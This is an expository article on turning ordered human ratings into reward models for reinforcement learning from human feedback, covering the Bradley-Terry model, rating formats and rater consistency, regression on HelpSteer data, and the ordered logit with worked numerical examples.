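# Modelling human preference ratings as ordered categories in reward learning

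## Ordered ratings and learned rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that it earns more reward in future. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but many other tasks have no such score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but hardly anyone could write a formula for one in terms of the robot's sensor readings. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned reward model in place of such a formula. The reward model is a function that takes a response or a stretch of behaviour and returns a single number.

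People usually judge answers in words, such as "fair" or "good" for a single answer or "slightly better" for a comparison, rather than in numbers with a known unit. These words have an order, but the distances between them are undefined, so the step from "fair" to "good" may not equal the step from "good" to "excellent". Turning the words into a usable reward requires an assumption about how a person's opinion of a response leads them to choose one word over its neighbours.

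### From judgements to a policy

The standard recipe for language models has three steps, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes at book length. Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing the text. They then collect human judgements of its responses and train a reward model on those judgements. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that established this recipe, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step.

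The reward model is usually a language model with a small added layer that converts the network's final internal state into one number. Developers train the whole model on the judgements. The policy is the system that learns from this number. It gives the probability of each possible action or, for a language model, of each possible response to a prompt.

Asking a person for every reward is impractical because a learning system may need thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side, on Atari games and simulated robots. In the first, the policy acted and an algorithm updated it to raise the predicted reward. In the second, the software picked pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, and sent them to a person, who marked the better clip, called a tie or declined to compare. The third kept refitting the reward function to all the comparisons so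 far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model evaluated the rest.

For language models, developers usually train the policy to maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model).

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the policy's probability for a response divided by the starting model's probability for it. It is zero when both models give every response the same probability. The coefficient β controls how far the policy can move from the starting model to increase reward, with a larger β keeping it closer. Developers limit this movement because the reward model only approximates what people value, and hard optimisation tends to find responses that score well for the wrong reasons.

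This objective depends on the spacing of rewards as well as their order. Two reward models can rank every response identically and still produce different policies, because the objective weighs the average reward against a penalty. For example, widening the gap between "good" and "excellent" from one unit to ten, with the same β, may let the policy move much further from the starting model to produce "excellent" responses. A method that converts ordered labels into rewards therefore has to choose the distances between them, which the labels don't specify.

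RLHF is now only part of how language models are trained after pretraining. For mathematics and code, developers often use rewards that a program can verify, so human ratings matter most for tasks that no program can check. Lambert places RLHF mainly in the stage concerned with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models learn from a simple kind of judgement: a person sees two responses and picks one. The usual link between such choices and a reward is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that A wins against B is A's share of the total:

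P(A over B) = strength(A) / (strength(A) + strength(B)).

Now write each strength as exp(r), where r is the reward and can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose response A has reward 5 and response B has reward 3. The difference is 2, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 is 0.88. The model therefore predicts that A wins 88 comparisons in 100 and B the other 12. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98.

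Rewards of −1 and −3 would have given the same 0.88, because only the difference enters the formula. Adding a constant to every reward therefore changes no predictions. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero and a constant spread before training the policy. Each extra unit of difference multiplies the odds in A's favour by about 2.7, wherever the two responses lie on the scale. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap in points predicting how often the stronger player wins.

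The unit of reward therefore depends on how inconsistent the choices are. The estimated difference is 2 because raters chose B 12 times in 100. If they had never chosen B, the data would put no upper limit on the difference, since a larger one would always fit slightly better. Raters also make mistakes that have little to do with how close the responses are, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Under this assumption, the predicted probability of choosing A at a difference of 2 falls from 0.88 to about 0.84, and it never exceeds 0.95, however large the difference.

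### What kind of data a rating is

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens proposed a classification of measurements that is still commonly used, although statisticians have argued over it ever since. Three of its levels matter here.

Nominal data are names without an order. The topic of a prompt (cookery, law, mathematics) is nominal, so one can count how often each topic occurs but not rank the topics. Ordinal data have an order but no known distances. "Bad", "fair" and "good" are ordinal, and coding them as 1, 2, 3 records the same information as coding them as 1, 2, 50. Interval data have meaningful differences, so the step from 10 °C to 15 °C equals the step from 20 °C to 25 °C, even though 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the choices well, its rewards behave like interval data, with an arbitrary zero and comparable differences.

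A rater's category is ordinal in both of the forms that appear in reward learning. An absolute rating is a category for one response or behaviour on its own. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked people for ratings of this sort on single stretches of an agent's behaviour. A graded comparison is a category for a pair, which records which of two responses is better and by how much. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, worked with labels of this kind. Both groups give a five-point example:

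| Position | Absolute rating of one item (White and colleagues) | Graded comparison of the first response with the second (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | very bad | worse than |
| 2 | bad | slightly worse |
| 3 | ok | same |
| 4 | good | slightly better |
| 5 | very good | better than |

Absolute and comparison ratings are easy to confuse in a data file because both are integers from 1 to 5 and practitioners call both "Likert scales". An absolute rating scores a single response, so a 3 means middling quality. A comparison rating records which of two responses is better, so swapping the responses should turn a 5 into a 1. A 3 in a comparison means the two are about equally good, though both may be superb or useless. As White and colleagues point out, a person who can only compare responses cannot report that A beats B but both are bad.

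Developers often collect more detail about preference strength than they use. For Llama 3, according to Liu and colleagues, Meta's annotators marked the preferred response as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better". Meta then merged the top two grades for training and dropped every pair in the bottom two. One reason is that the Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, so it cannot represent grades. A model of ordered labels needs a probability for each category.

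### Probabilities over categories

A categorical distribution is a list of probabilities, one for each of K categories, none of them negative and all of them adding up to 1. For some response the probabilities of the five absolute ratings might be

very bad 0.01, bad 0.04, ok 0.22, good 0.46, very good 0.27.

Models often produce such a list with the softmax rule, which starts from one score s(k) per category. The scores can be any numbers. The rule exponentiates each and divides by the total:

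p(k) = exp(s(k)) / (exp(s(1)) + exp(s(2)) + … + exp(s(K))).

Softmax turns scores of 0, 1 and 2 into probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. When there are two options and their scores are their rewards, softmax is the Bradley-Terry formula. Softmax does not depend on the order of the categories, so rearranging the scores only rearranges the probabilities in the same way. A softmax model of ordered ratings therefore has to get its order from how the scores depend on the reward.

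To fit a model, one needs a measure of how well its probabilities match the labels that people actually gave. The likelihood is the probability of all those labels under the model, as a function of the model's adjustable parameters θ. Write p(k | x, θ) for the model's probability of category k for item x. If item x(i) received label y(i), and the labels are independent once the model has taken the items into account, then

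likelihood(θ) = p(y(1) | x(1), θ) × p(y(2) | x(2), θ) × … × p(y(n) | x(n), θ).

Maximum likelihood means choosing the θ that makes this product as large as possible.

Machine learning papers more often speak of minimising cross-entropy. For a target distribution q and a predicted distribution p, the cross-entropy is

H(q, p) = −(q(1) log p(1) + q(2) log p(2) + … + q(K) log p(K)).

When a rater has chosen one category, q puts 1 on that category and 0 on the others, so the loss reduces to −log p(y), which is larger when the model assigns the chosen label a lower probability. In the example above, with natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.46 = 0.78 for the label "good" and −log 0.04 = 3.22 for the label "bad".

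Summing the cross-entropy over the data gives −log p(y(1) | x(1), θ) − … − log p(y(n) | x(n), θ). This equals −log likelihood(θ), since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, the θ that minimises total cross-entropy also maximises the likelihood. For a choice between two responses, the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the standard loss for reward models. White and colleagues use the version with one term per rating category.

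If 100 people rate the same response and 46 of them choose "good", the model that minimises the average loss on these ratings gives "good" a probability of 0.46 and matches the other observed frequencies too. Any other prediction has a higher average loss, and the excess is the KL divergence of the predicted distribution from the observed frequencies. Minimising the loss therefore leads a model to reproduce the spread of the ratings. A model that put all its confidence on the most popular answer would have a large loss on the other 54 ratings.

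Minimizing cross-entropy is equivalent to maximizing likelihood when each label is one of the model's possible outcomes. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip. Cross-entropy is still defined for this target, but a two-outcome model cannot produce a tie, so the loss on that pair is no longer the negative log-probability of the person's answer.

### A label as one draw

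In this model of how ratings arise, each response has a reward that nobody observes. The reward determines a label distribution, which gives the probability of each category. The rater's label is a single draw from that distribution.

Christiano and colleagues already described the reward as a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments", and the Bradley-Terry model covers the case of two categories. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extend that model to graded comparisons with the ordered logit, which places thresholds between neighbouring categories. They criticise most earlier treatments of graded comparisons for using loss functions without modelling how a person arrives at a grade.

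A small invented example shows how labels bear on a reward under this account. Suppose rewards of −2, 0 and 2 produce these label distributions:

| Reward | very bad | bad | ok | good | very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.27 |

Three raters independently label one response "good", "good" and "ok". If its reward is 2, the probability of these labels is 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.22, or about 0.047. If its reward is 0, the probability is 0.22 × 0.22 × 0.46, or about 0.022. The labels favour the higher reward by roughly two to one, which is weak evidence. The "ok" lowers the estimated reward but does not contradict the two "good" labels, since a response with reward 2 should receive an "ok" about one time in five. The calculation does not use the numbers 3 and 4 for "ok" and "good",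 or assume that the categories are equally spaced.

In practice, such a table is rarely available. A reward model has to learn the reward of each response from its text, and usually also how rewards map to label probabilities, often from a single label per item. One label provides little evidence about a single response, but the same parameters apply to thousands of responses, so fitting them pools the evidence.

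The randomness in the draw can have several sources. The same rater may answer differently on another day. Raters may also differ in what they value; Liu and colleagues treat the annotator as drawn at random from everyone who uses the language. Two people who think equally well of a response may also read the scale differently, so one person's "good" is another's "very good". The distribution in the table's bottom row could describe either one person whose answers vary or a hundred people with firm but differing views.

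## What to ask raters and how many categories to offer

The probability of each label depends on what raters are asked as well as on the response, so developers must decide before collecting data whether raters will judge responses singly or in pairs, and how many categories to offer. There is little evidence on either decision, and much of it comes from small studies of simulated robots, paintings or speech, with fewer experiments on text.

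### What each format can express

Suppose a chatbot gives two dangerously wrong answers to a medical question, one a little clearer than the other. In a graded comparison, a rater would mark the clearer one "slightly better", and the label would not record that both are wrong. With absolute ratings, she would mark both "very bad", and the ratings would not show that one is clearer.

How much detail ratings lose depends on how raters spread their answers. If they use K categories equally often, two randomly chosen responses share a category with probability 1/K, which is 50% for two categories, 20% for five and 12.5% for eight. Each extra category therefore resolves fewer ties than the one before. Real ratings are often lopsided. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives the distribution of human 1-to-5 scores in SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Coherence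 scores are well spread, and two random scores match about 25% of the time. For factual consistency, 89% of the scores are 5 and two random scores match about 80% of the time, so the five-point scale separates fewer summaries than an evenly used two-point scale would.

Ties of this kind can hide a clear preference. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports tests of AI judges, not people, on recorded speech. When the researchers padded recordings with silence, one judge gave 84–86% of them the same whole-number score as before, but in direct comparisons it preferred the padded version only about 7% of the time.

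Some comparison forms recover part of the missing information about absolute quality. The instructions in *Aya Model* (2024), which describes a multilingual language model, let raters answer "Both good" or "Both bad" when neither completion stands out. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) uses the same two options for synthetic speech in Indian languages. These options help only with ties, because when a rater picks a winner, the answer still doesn't show whether the winner was any good.

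Developers can also collect both ratings and comparisons. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings, which give a quick overall picture, and then using comparisons to separate items within a category. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined the two for 150 Chinese paintings. It took the order mainly from comparisons and used ratings on which experts agreed closely to fix positions on a scale from 1 to 5. Scores from two different fitting methods differed by 0.157 on average with those fixed points, and by 0.282 without them.

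### Speed and effort

White and colleagues asked 20 people without expertise in the tasks to train simulated robots. Seven worked on Cheetah, a running robot, seven on Swimmer, and six on teaching a one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes rating single clips and 30 minutes choosing the better of two, in random order with a ten-minute break. The clips lasted one to two seconds. On average, participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 preferences. The gap was largest for Cheetah, where a preference took more than twice as long as a rating. This was mainly because the paired clips looked very similar.

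The study offered only two rating categories, so it does not show how quickly people rate on finer scales. Choosing between "good" and "bad" is probably quicker than choosing among seven grades. A two-category rating carries at most one bit of information, the same as a choice between two clips, so the speed advantage of rating is only that participants produced more labels per minute. They got through more clips when comparing, about 17 a minute against 14 when rating.

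In the questionnaires, participants described comparisons as more demanding and difficult than ratings, and said comparisons left them more insecure and discouraged. They also thought they had done the task better with ratings, yet they liked the two methods equally. One participant preferred comparisons because they were more challenging.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, used finer scales and still found little strain. Eight people rated clips of a robot arm, a hopping robot or both, in sessions of about an hour, and then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. On a scale from 1 to 7, overall workload averaged 2.05 and mental demand averaged 2.29. The first three participants did not complete the questionnaire because it was introduced partway through the study. Nobody made comparisons, so the low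 score is evidence that rating is manageable, but not that it is easier than comparing.

These findings may not transfer to long text. A rater can take in a two-second clip quickly, but two long answers take time to read, and she may forget some of the first while reading the second. But seeing an alternative can also make an answer's flaws easier to spot. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), whose *Uni-RLHF* platform collects several kinds of feedback, say that ratings can be less demanding but that crowdsourcing projects tend to prefer comparisons.

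The total time also depends on how many judgements the design needs. Fifty items need 50 ratings from each rater, but they form 1,225 possible pairs. Zhao and colleagues used 612 of those pairs for each set of 50 paintings. The median time was 12 to 46 seconds per painting, depending on the expert, and 21 to 28 seconds per pair. A single comparison was therefore not clearly slower than a single rating, but in total the 15 experts spent roughly 7 hours rating and 108 hours comparing. Training a reward model does not require comparing so many of the possible pairs, because the model generalises across responses.

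### Whether ratings and comparisons agree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) provides the main evidence on language-model responses. The study used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot. Four crowdworkers compared each pair, with a tie allowed, and four rated each response from 1 to 7. The researchers pooled the labels of three workers per item and checked whether the response with the higher rating also won the direct comparison. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of pairs.

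That figure counts every mismatch equally, including those where one format produced a tie:

| Result of the two formats | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Among the pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Such outright reversals are common, but much rarer than one would expect from the headline.

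Some of this conflict is ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one worker's comparison matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons. But the table uses pooled labels on both sides, which should agree better than one person's. Changing the format therefore probably adds some conflict, but the 59% greatly overstates how much.

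The paper explains that extra conflict inconsistently. Its abstract reports that people rated denser responses higher but favoured accuracy when comparing responses. In its worked example, the workers who compared responses preferred the denser one, while the workers who rated them marked it down.

The ratings and comparisons also came from different people. Zhao and colleagues say the study used the same annotators for both, but the appendix by Bansal and colleagues lists 13 workers for ratings and another 13 for comparisons. Differences between the groups could explain some of the conflict.

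Zhao and colleagues had the same people make both comparisons and ratings, though of paintings instead of text. Five specialists in each of three types of Chinese painting judged 50 works on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. To measure agreement, they turned each expert's answers into a ranking and calculated Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for unrelated rankings to 1 for identical ones. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. To compare the two formats directly, they also converted the ratings into verdicts on the same 612 pairs. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 28.7% when the verdicts came from their ratings.

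This is good evidence that comparisons make experts agree more, but every expert did the ratings first and the comparisons after a two-day rest, so familiarity with the paintings may have helped the comparisons. The researchers also matched the two methods on the number of verdicts but not on hours of work, so it is unclear whether a developer with a fixed budget could close the gap in agreement by collecting ratings from more people.

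Raters may also be inconsistent with their own earlier judgements. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies how people want language models to use memory, and its participants compared responses on a five-level scale. Ten of them repeated some of their judgements three days later with their earlier answers hidden, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Suppose a person chooses the response she favours with probability p, independently each time. Ignoring ties, she repeats her choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.68 when p = 0.8. If all pairs are equally difficult, the result is therefore compatible with people who have stable leanings but choose the other response one time in five.

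The repeat judgements were least reliable for pairs originally rated "slightly better", and the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. That is reasonable because a test needs reliable labels, but unreliability is a weaker reason to discard pairs from training. A model that treats labels as random draws predicts frequent reversals when two responses have similar rewards, so a mixture of answers is evidence that the rewards are close.

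A tie option raises a similar problem, because people differ in how readily they use it. In the painting study, the share of comparisons that each expert called a tie ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and experts who called more ties agreed less with the group. Under the Aya instructions, raters should use ties sparingly. This reduces ties chosen out of laziness, but it also pushes raters to choose a winner when they see no difference.

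### The number of categories

White and colleagues tested scales with two to eight categories. One of the researchers rated clips of the Cheetah robot, with three training runs for each scale. Policies did better with three to seven categories than with two or eight. They suggest that very fine scales are hard to use consistently because the categories stop having a clear meaning.

The test had only three runs per scale, and the rater knew both the task and the method. It measured the trained robot's performance, which only indirectly reflects how well a person uses a scale. The test gives some reason to avoid two categories but little basis for choosing between five and seven.

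A related experiment with simulated raters casts doubt on rater confusion as the explanation for the upper limit. A program assigned each clip to a category according to its true score. More categories helped on one robot task, Walker, but hurt on another, Quadruped, even though a program does not get confused by fine distinctions. White and colleagues point to the evenly spaced boundaries that the program used. Kharyal and colleagues found that their own fitting method remained stable as the number of categories changed, while that of White and colleagues got worse. The best number of categories therefore depends partly on the model that will use the labels.

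Kharyal and colleagues let participants choose their own scale, with a minimum of two categories. People used between 4 and 12, averaging 6.22 for the robot arm and 6.57 for the hopping robot. They could extend the scale as they rated, for example by giving a −1 to a clip worse than any they had rated 0. These counts show how many categories people find comfortable, but not whether someone with 12 uses them all reliably. Letting people choose their own scales also complicates the data, since a 4 can be the top grade for one person and a middling one for another.

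### Uneven use and shifting standards

Letting participants choose their own scale did not fill the categories evenly. In the same study, some participants put only one clip into certain categories, and a single example gives a model little evidence about where a category begins. Text ratings can be just as lopsided. About 80% of the human ratings collected by Bansal and colleagues were above the midpoint of 4, and a large share were a perfect 7. White and colleagues add that the imbalance can grow during training, because new clips come from a policy that keeps changing. Developers can reduce the imbalance by choosing items of varied quality, though the proportions of ratings then no longer reflect what the policy usually produces.

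People also use the same scale differently. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated generated text from eight systems, and their average ratings were 2.86, 3.31 and 4.35. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance level, was 0.014. Differences in severity can't fully explain this, because the correlations between raters, which ignore differences in average severity, were also below 0.2. The raters hardly agreed on which texts were better, and correcting each person's average would not fix that. The rater-specific models described later can adjust for severity.

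One remedy is to describe what each category means. Zhao and colleagues described each of the five levels of every quality and showed the experts reference paintings for each level, which stayed visible in a side panel. Individual experts' average scores still ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Some of the spread in averages may reflect real differences between the paintings, since the three groups of experts judged different ones. Every expert had the descriptions and examples, so the study can't show how much they helped.

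Detailed descriptions make ratings more uniform, but they also replace some of the rater's judgement with the developer's, which matters if the purpose is to learn what raters value. For example, Kharyal and colleagues told participants how to order typical behaviours of the hopping robot, from falling over at once to making several hops in a row.

A rater's standards can also change during the work. A rater who has watched a robot fall for ten minutes may call the first successful hop "very good", then rate an identical hop "ok" half an hour later. Kharyal and colleagues connect this to response shift, a term from health research for changes in people's internal standards over time. White and colleagues mention attention and fatigue as further causes and leave measuring inconsistency to future work. Comparisons reduce the problem somewhat, because the rater judges both items at the same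 time and any stricter standard applies to both.

Repeating items is a simple way to detect drift. Zhao and colleagues gave each expert 10 repeated paintings and 30 repeated pairs, and the experts gave the same answer on the pairs 78% to 93% of the time. Spacing the repeats across a whole session would also show whether later ratings are systematically harsher, which an agreement rate alone does not measure.

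### Choosing a format

- Absolute ratings are the better choice when developers need to know whether a response is acceptable at all, or when raters must cover many short items quickly.
- Graded comparisons are better for responses of similar quality to the same prompt, especially if most of them would land in one rating category.
- "Both good" and "both bad" options are worth adding to comparisons when poor responses are common. They cost raters little.
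- Collecting both formats makes sense when the reward needs a fine order and a meaningful zero. Comparing only items that received the same rating keeps the cost down.
- Five categories are a sensible starting point for ratings. A pilot in which raters judge some items twice can show whether they can use more, and a pile-up in the top category calls for harder items or a finer division of the upper end.

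## From ratings as numbers to thresholds on a reward scale

The simplest way to learn from absolute ratings is to treat the category numbers as measurements. A developer codes "very bad" to "very good" as 1 to 5 and trains the reward model to output the number the rater chose. Statisticians call this regression, and call any model that treats ordinal codes as measured quantities a metric model. Reward models of this type do well on standard tests, although their assumptions cannot be exactly true of ratings.

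### What squared error assumes

Regression usually minimises the squared error, (y − r)², where y is the number assigned to the rating and r is the model's output for the response. Suppose y equals r plus Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation s for every response. The probability density of y is then proportional to exp(−(y − r)² / (2s²)), and its negative logarithm is (y − r)² / (2s²) plus a constant. Minimising squared error is therefore equivalent to maximising likelihood under this assumption.

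The coding also treats all steps between adjacent ratings as equal. Predicting 1 for a response rated 2 incurs the same loss as predicting 4 for one rated 5, even if raters see little difference between "very bad" and "bad" and reserve "very good" for rare cases.

The noise in ratings cannot be constant across a scale with a minimum and maximum. On a scale from 1 to 5, a response with an average rating of 3 could have half its raters choosing 1 and half choosing 5, which gives a standard deviation of 2. When the average is 4.9, the standard deviation cannot exceed about 0.62, even if everyone who does not choose 5 chooses 1.

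Regression can still be useful when these assumptions fail. The mean minimizes average squared error for any distribution of ratings, so with enough data, regression learns the expected rating, which is the average of the category numbers weighted by their probabilities. This quantity is well defined, but it depends on the arbitrary codes 1 to 5 and flattens out near both ends of the scale.

### Regression on HelpSteer ratings

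NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the main example of this approach for language models. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) released ratings of 21,362 responses, with two responses to each of 10,681 prompts. At least three annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The reward model's final layer outputs five numbers, one per attribute, and training minimises the squared error between these numbers and the ratings. A version with 340 billion parameters scored 92.0% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. This was the top result on the RewardBench leaderboard in June 2024.

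Wang and colleagues argue that ratings contain more information than a choice between two responses. A model that predicts verbosity separately is less likely to score a response as high quality just because it is long. Ratings also fix the zero point of the reward. In a Bradley-Terry model, that point is arbitrary for each prompt, so rewards for different prompts are not comparable.

The coherence scores show how badly a normal distribution can fit ratings. They average 3.64 out of 4, with a standard deviation of 0.65, and a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would put 29% of its probability above 4, where no rating exists. The Gaussian assumption applies to the noise around each prediction rather than to the ratings as a whole, but most responses are rated close to the maximum, so that noise cannot be symmetric either.

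Comparing regression with Bradley-Terry training is difficult because ratings and preferences usually come from different datasets. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, released graded comparisons of the HelpSteer2 response pairs and trained both kinds of model from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct:

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes | 92.4 |
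| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with more weight on strong preferences | 92.7 |
| The same weighted version, starting from the helpfulness regression model | 93.7 |

RewardBench has 2,985 items, so each score has a standard error of roughly half a point from chance alone. Regression scored about the same as the better Bradley-Terry version, and the combined method's small lead could be due to chance.

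*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) repeated the comparison on the same data with a pool of base models, and regression won "by a large margin". Part of that margin may come from regression having more training data. The preference set leaves out pairs without a clear preference, so it has 6,766 training pairs, against about 10,100 pairs with ratings.

The next dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), nevertheless moved away from attribute ratings. Its conventional reward models learn from graded comparisons with the weighted Bradley-Terry loss, and the others write a critique before they give a score. Regression remains competitive where ratings exist, but is no longer the default even in the project that popularised it. None of these studies tested an ordered model of single ratings. RewardBench also checks only which response in a pair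 scores higher, so good results on it are no evidence that the distances between rewards are right.

### How metric models go wrong

*Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) examined every article in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert". All of those that analysed ordinal data used a metric model. The paper showed that metric models can find differences that do not exist, miss differences that do, and reverse the order of two groups. Averaging several ratings did not solve these problems, which matters for datasets that pool the scores of several annotators.

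One of their examples uses star ratings of two films. A t test, which compares the average ratings, strongly favoured one film, but an ordered model strongly favoured the other. The ordered model also fitted the ratings much better, according to Kruschke's blog post about the example, *Which movie (treatment, group) is better?* (2018).

Two invented films show how such a reversal can happen. Suppose viewers' opinions of a film follow a normal distribution on an unbounded scale. A viewer gives one star for an opinion below −1.5, two stars between −1.5 and −0.5, three between −0.5 and 0.5, four between 0.5 and 1.5, and five above 1.5.

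| Film | Mean opinion | Standard deviation | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Average stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 3.93 |
| B | 1.5 | 3 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 3.72 |

Film B has the higher mean opinion but the lower mean rating, because its admirers cannot give more than five stars however much they loved it, while its detractors can give as few as one.

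It is debatable which film is better. Someone who wants to avoid a bad evening could reasonably choose A, and Kruschke agrees in his replies to readers that the mean opinion is not the only guide to quality. The mean for B also depends on assuming that opinions stay normally distributed beyond the last threshold, where every opinion gets five stars.

The films in this example differ in both the average and the spread of opinion. If the same thresholds and noise apply to every response, a higher reward always means a higher expected rating. Regression and an ordered model then give the same order of responses and differ only in the distances between them.

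Regression is therefore good enough when developers only need to rank responses, such as to pick the best of several drafts, and raters disagree about equally on all of them. It also does little harm when most ratings fall in the middle categories and the categories are about equally wide. In HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the difference in two responses' helpfulness scores and the strength of the preference between them, which gives some support for equal widths. But annotators stated the preference right after rating both responses, so the two were likely to agree, and the correlation can be high even if the top end of the scale is compressed.

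The case for an ordered model is stronger when many responses reach the top category and a policy will train on the distances between rewards. In a tutorial on ordinal models, Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) argue that checking whether it is safe to treat ratings as numbers often requires fitting an ordered model anyway, so one can simply use that model.

### The ordered logit

An ordered model keeps the reward on an unbounded scale and estimates from the labels where each category begins. Suppose a response has reward r. When a rater reads it, she forms an impression

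u = r + e,

where e is random noise. The scale has K − 1 thresholds, t(1) < t(2) < … < t(K−1), and she chooses category k when her impression is above t(k−1) but not above t(k). For the end categories, set t(0) to minus infinity and t(K) to plus infinity.

She chooses category k or a lower one exactly when r + e ≤ t(k), that is, when e ≤ t(k) − r. If e has the standard logistic distribution, the probability that it falls below a value z is σ(z), the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. Hence

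P(label ≤ k) = σ(t(k) − r).

The probability of exactly k is the difference between two neighbouring values:

P(label = k) = σ(t(k) − r) − σ(t(k−1) − r).

With two categories and a threshold at 0, the ordered logit reduces to ordinary logistic regression, and the probability of the upper category is σ(r), where r is the reward. Thresholds can also divide the difference in reward between two responses, which gives a model of graded comparisons.

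If the noise is normal instead of logistic, the cumulative normal distribution Φ replaces σ and the model is the ordered probit. The ordered logit and probit usually fit about equally well. Christensen, in *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal*, suggests choosing the noise distribution that is easier to interpret when the fits are similar. Standard logistic noise has a standard deviation of 1.81, compared with 1 for the standard normal, so logit rewards are somewhat less than twice as large as probit ones.

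The choice between logit and probit matters more for careless labels, because the logistic distribution has heavier tails than the normal. If a rater mistakenly clicks "very bad" for a response whose reward is 10 units above the lowest threshold, the loss is about 10 under the logit and about 18 under a probit with the same standard deviation. The gap grows with distance from the threshold, so a few wrong clicks can distort a probit reward model more than a logit one.

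The model is much older than reward learning. Jackman's *Models for Ordered Outcomes* (2000) traces the ordered probit to Aitchison and Silvey's 1957 work in biostatistics. Bürkner and Vuorre credit the logistic version to Walker and Duncan in 1967. Psychometricians call the same structure the graded response model, which Samejima developed in 1969 for test questions with ordered answers. In 1980 Peter McCullagh set out a general theory of regression for ordinal data and named the logistic version the proportional odds model.

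### A five-category example

Take thresholds of −2, −0.5, 1 and 2.5 and a response with reward 0.4:

| Category | Upper threshold minus reward | P(this category or lower) | P(this category) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very bad | −2.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2, bad | −0.9 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 3, ok | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| 4, good | 2.1 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| 5, very good | none | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The reward lies in the "ok" interval, between −0.5 and 1, yet almost two raters in three choose another label. Multiplying the category numbers by the unrounded probabilities and adding them up gives an expected rating of 3.09. (The invented table of label distributions at rewards of −2, 0 and 2, in the introduction to labels as random draws, is also an ordered logit, with thresholds at −3, −1, 1 and 3.)

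The same thresholds show how regression compresses the ends of the scale. Each row below raises the reward by 1.5:

| Reward | Expected rating | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.55 | |
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
| 2.5 | 4.26 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 4.76 | 0.50 |
| 5.5 | 4.94 | 0.18 |

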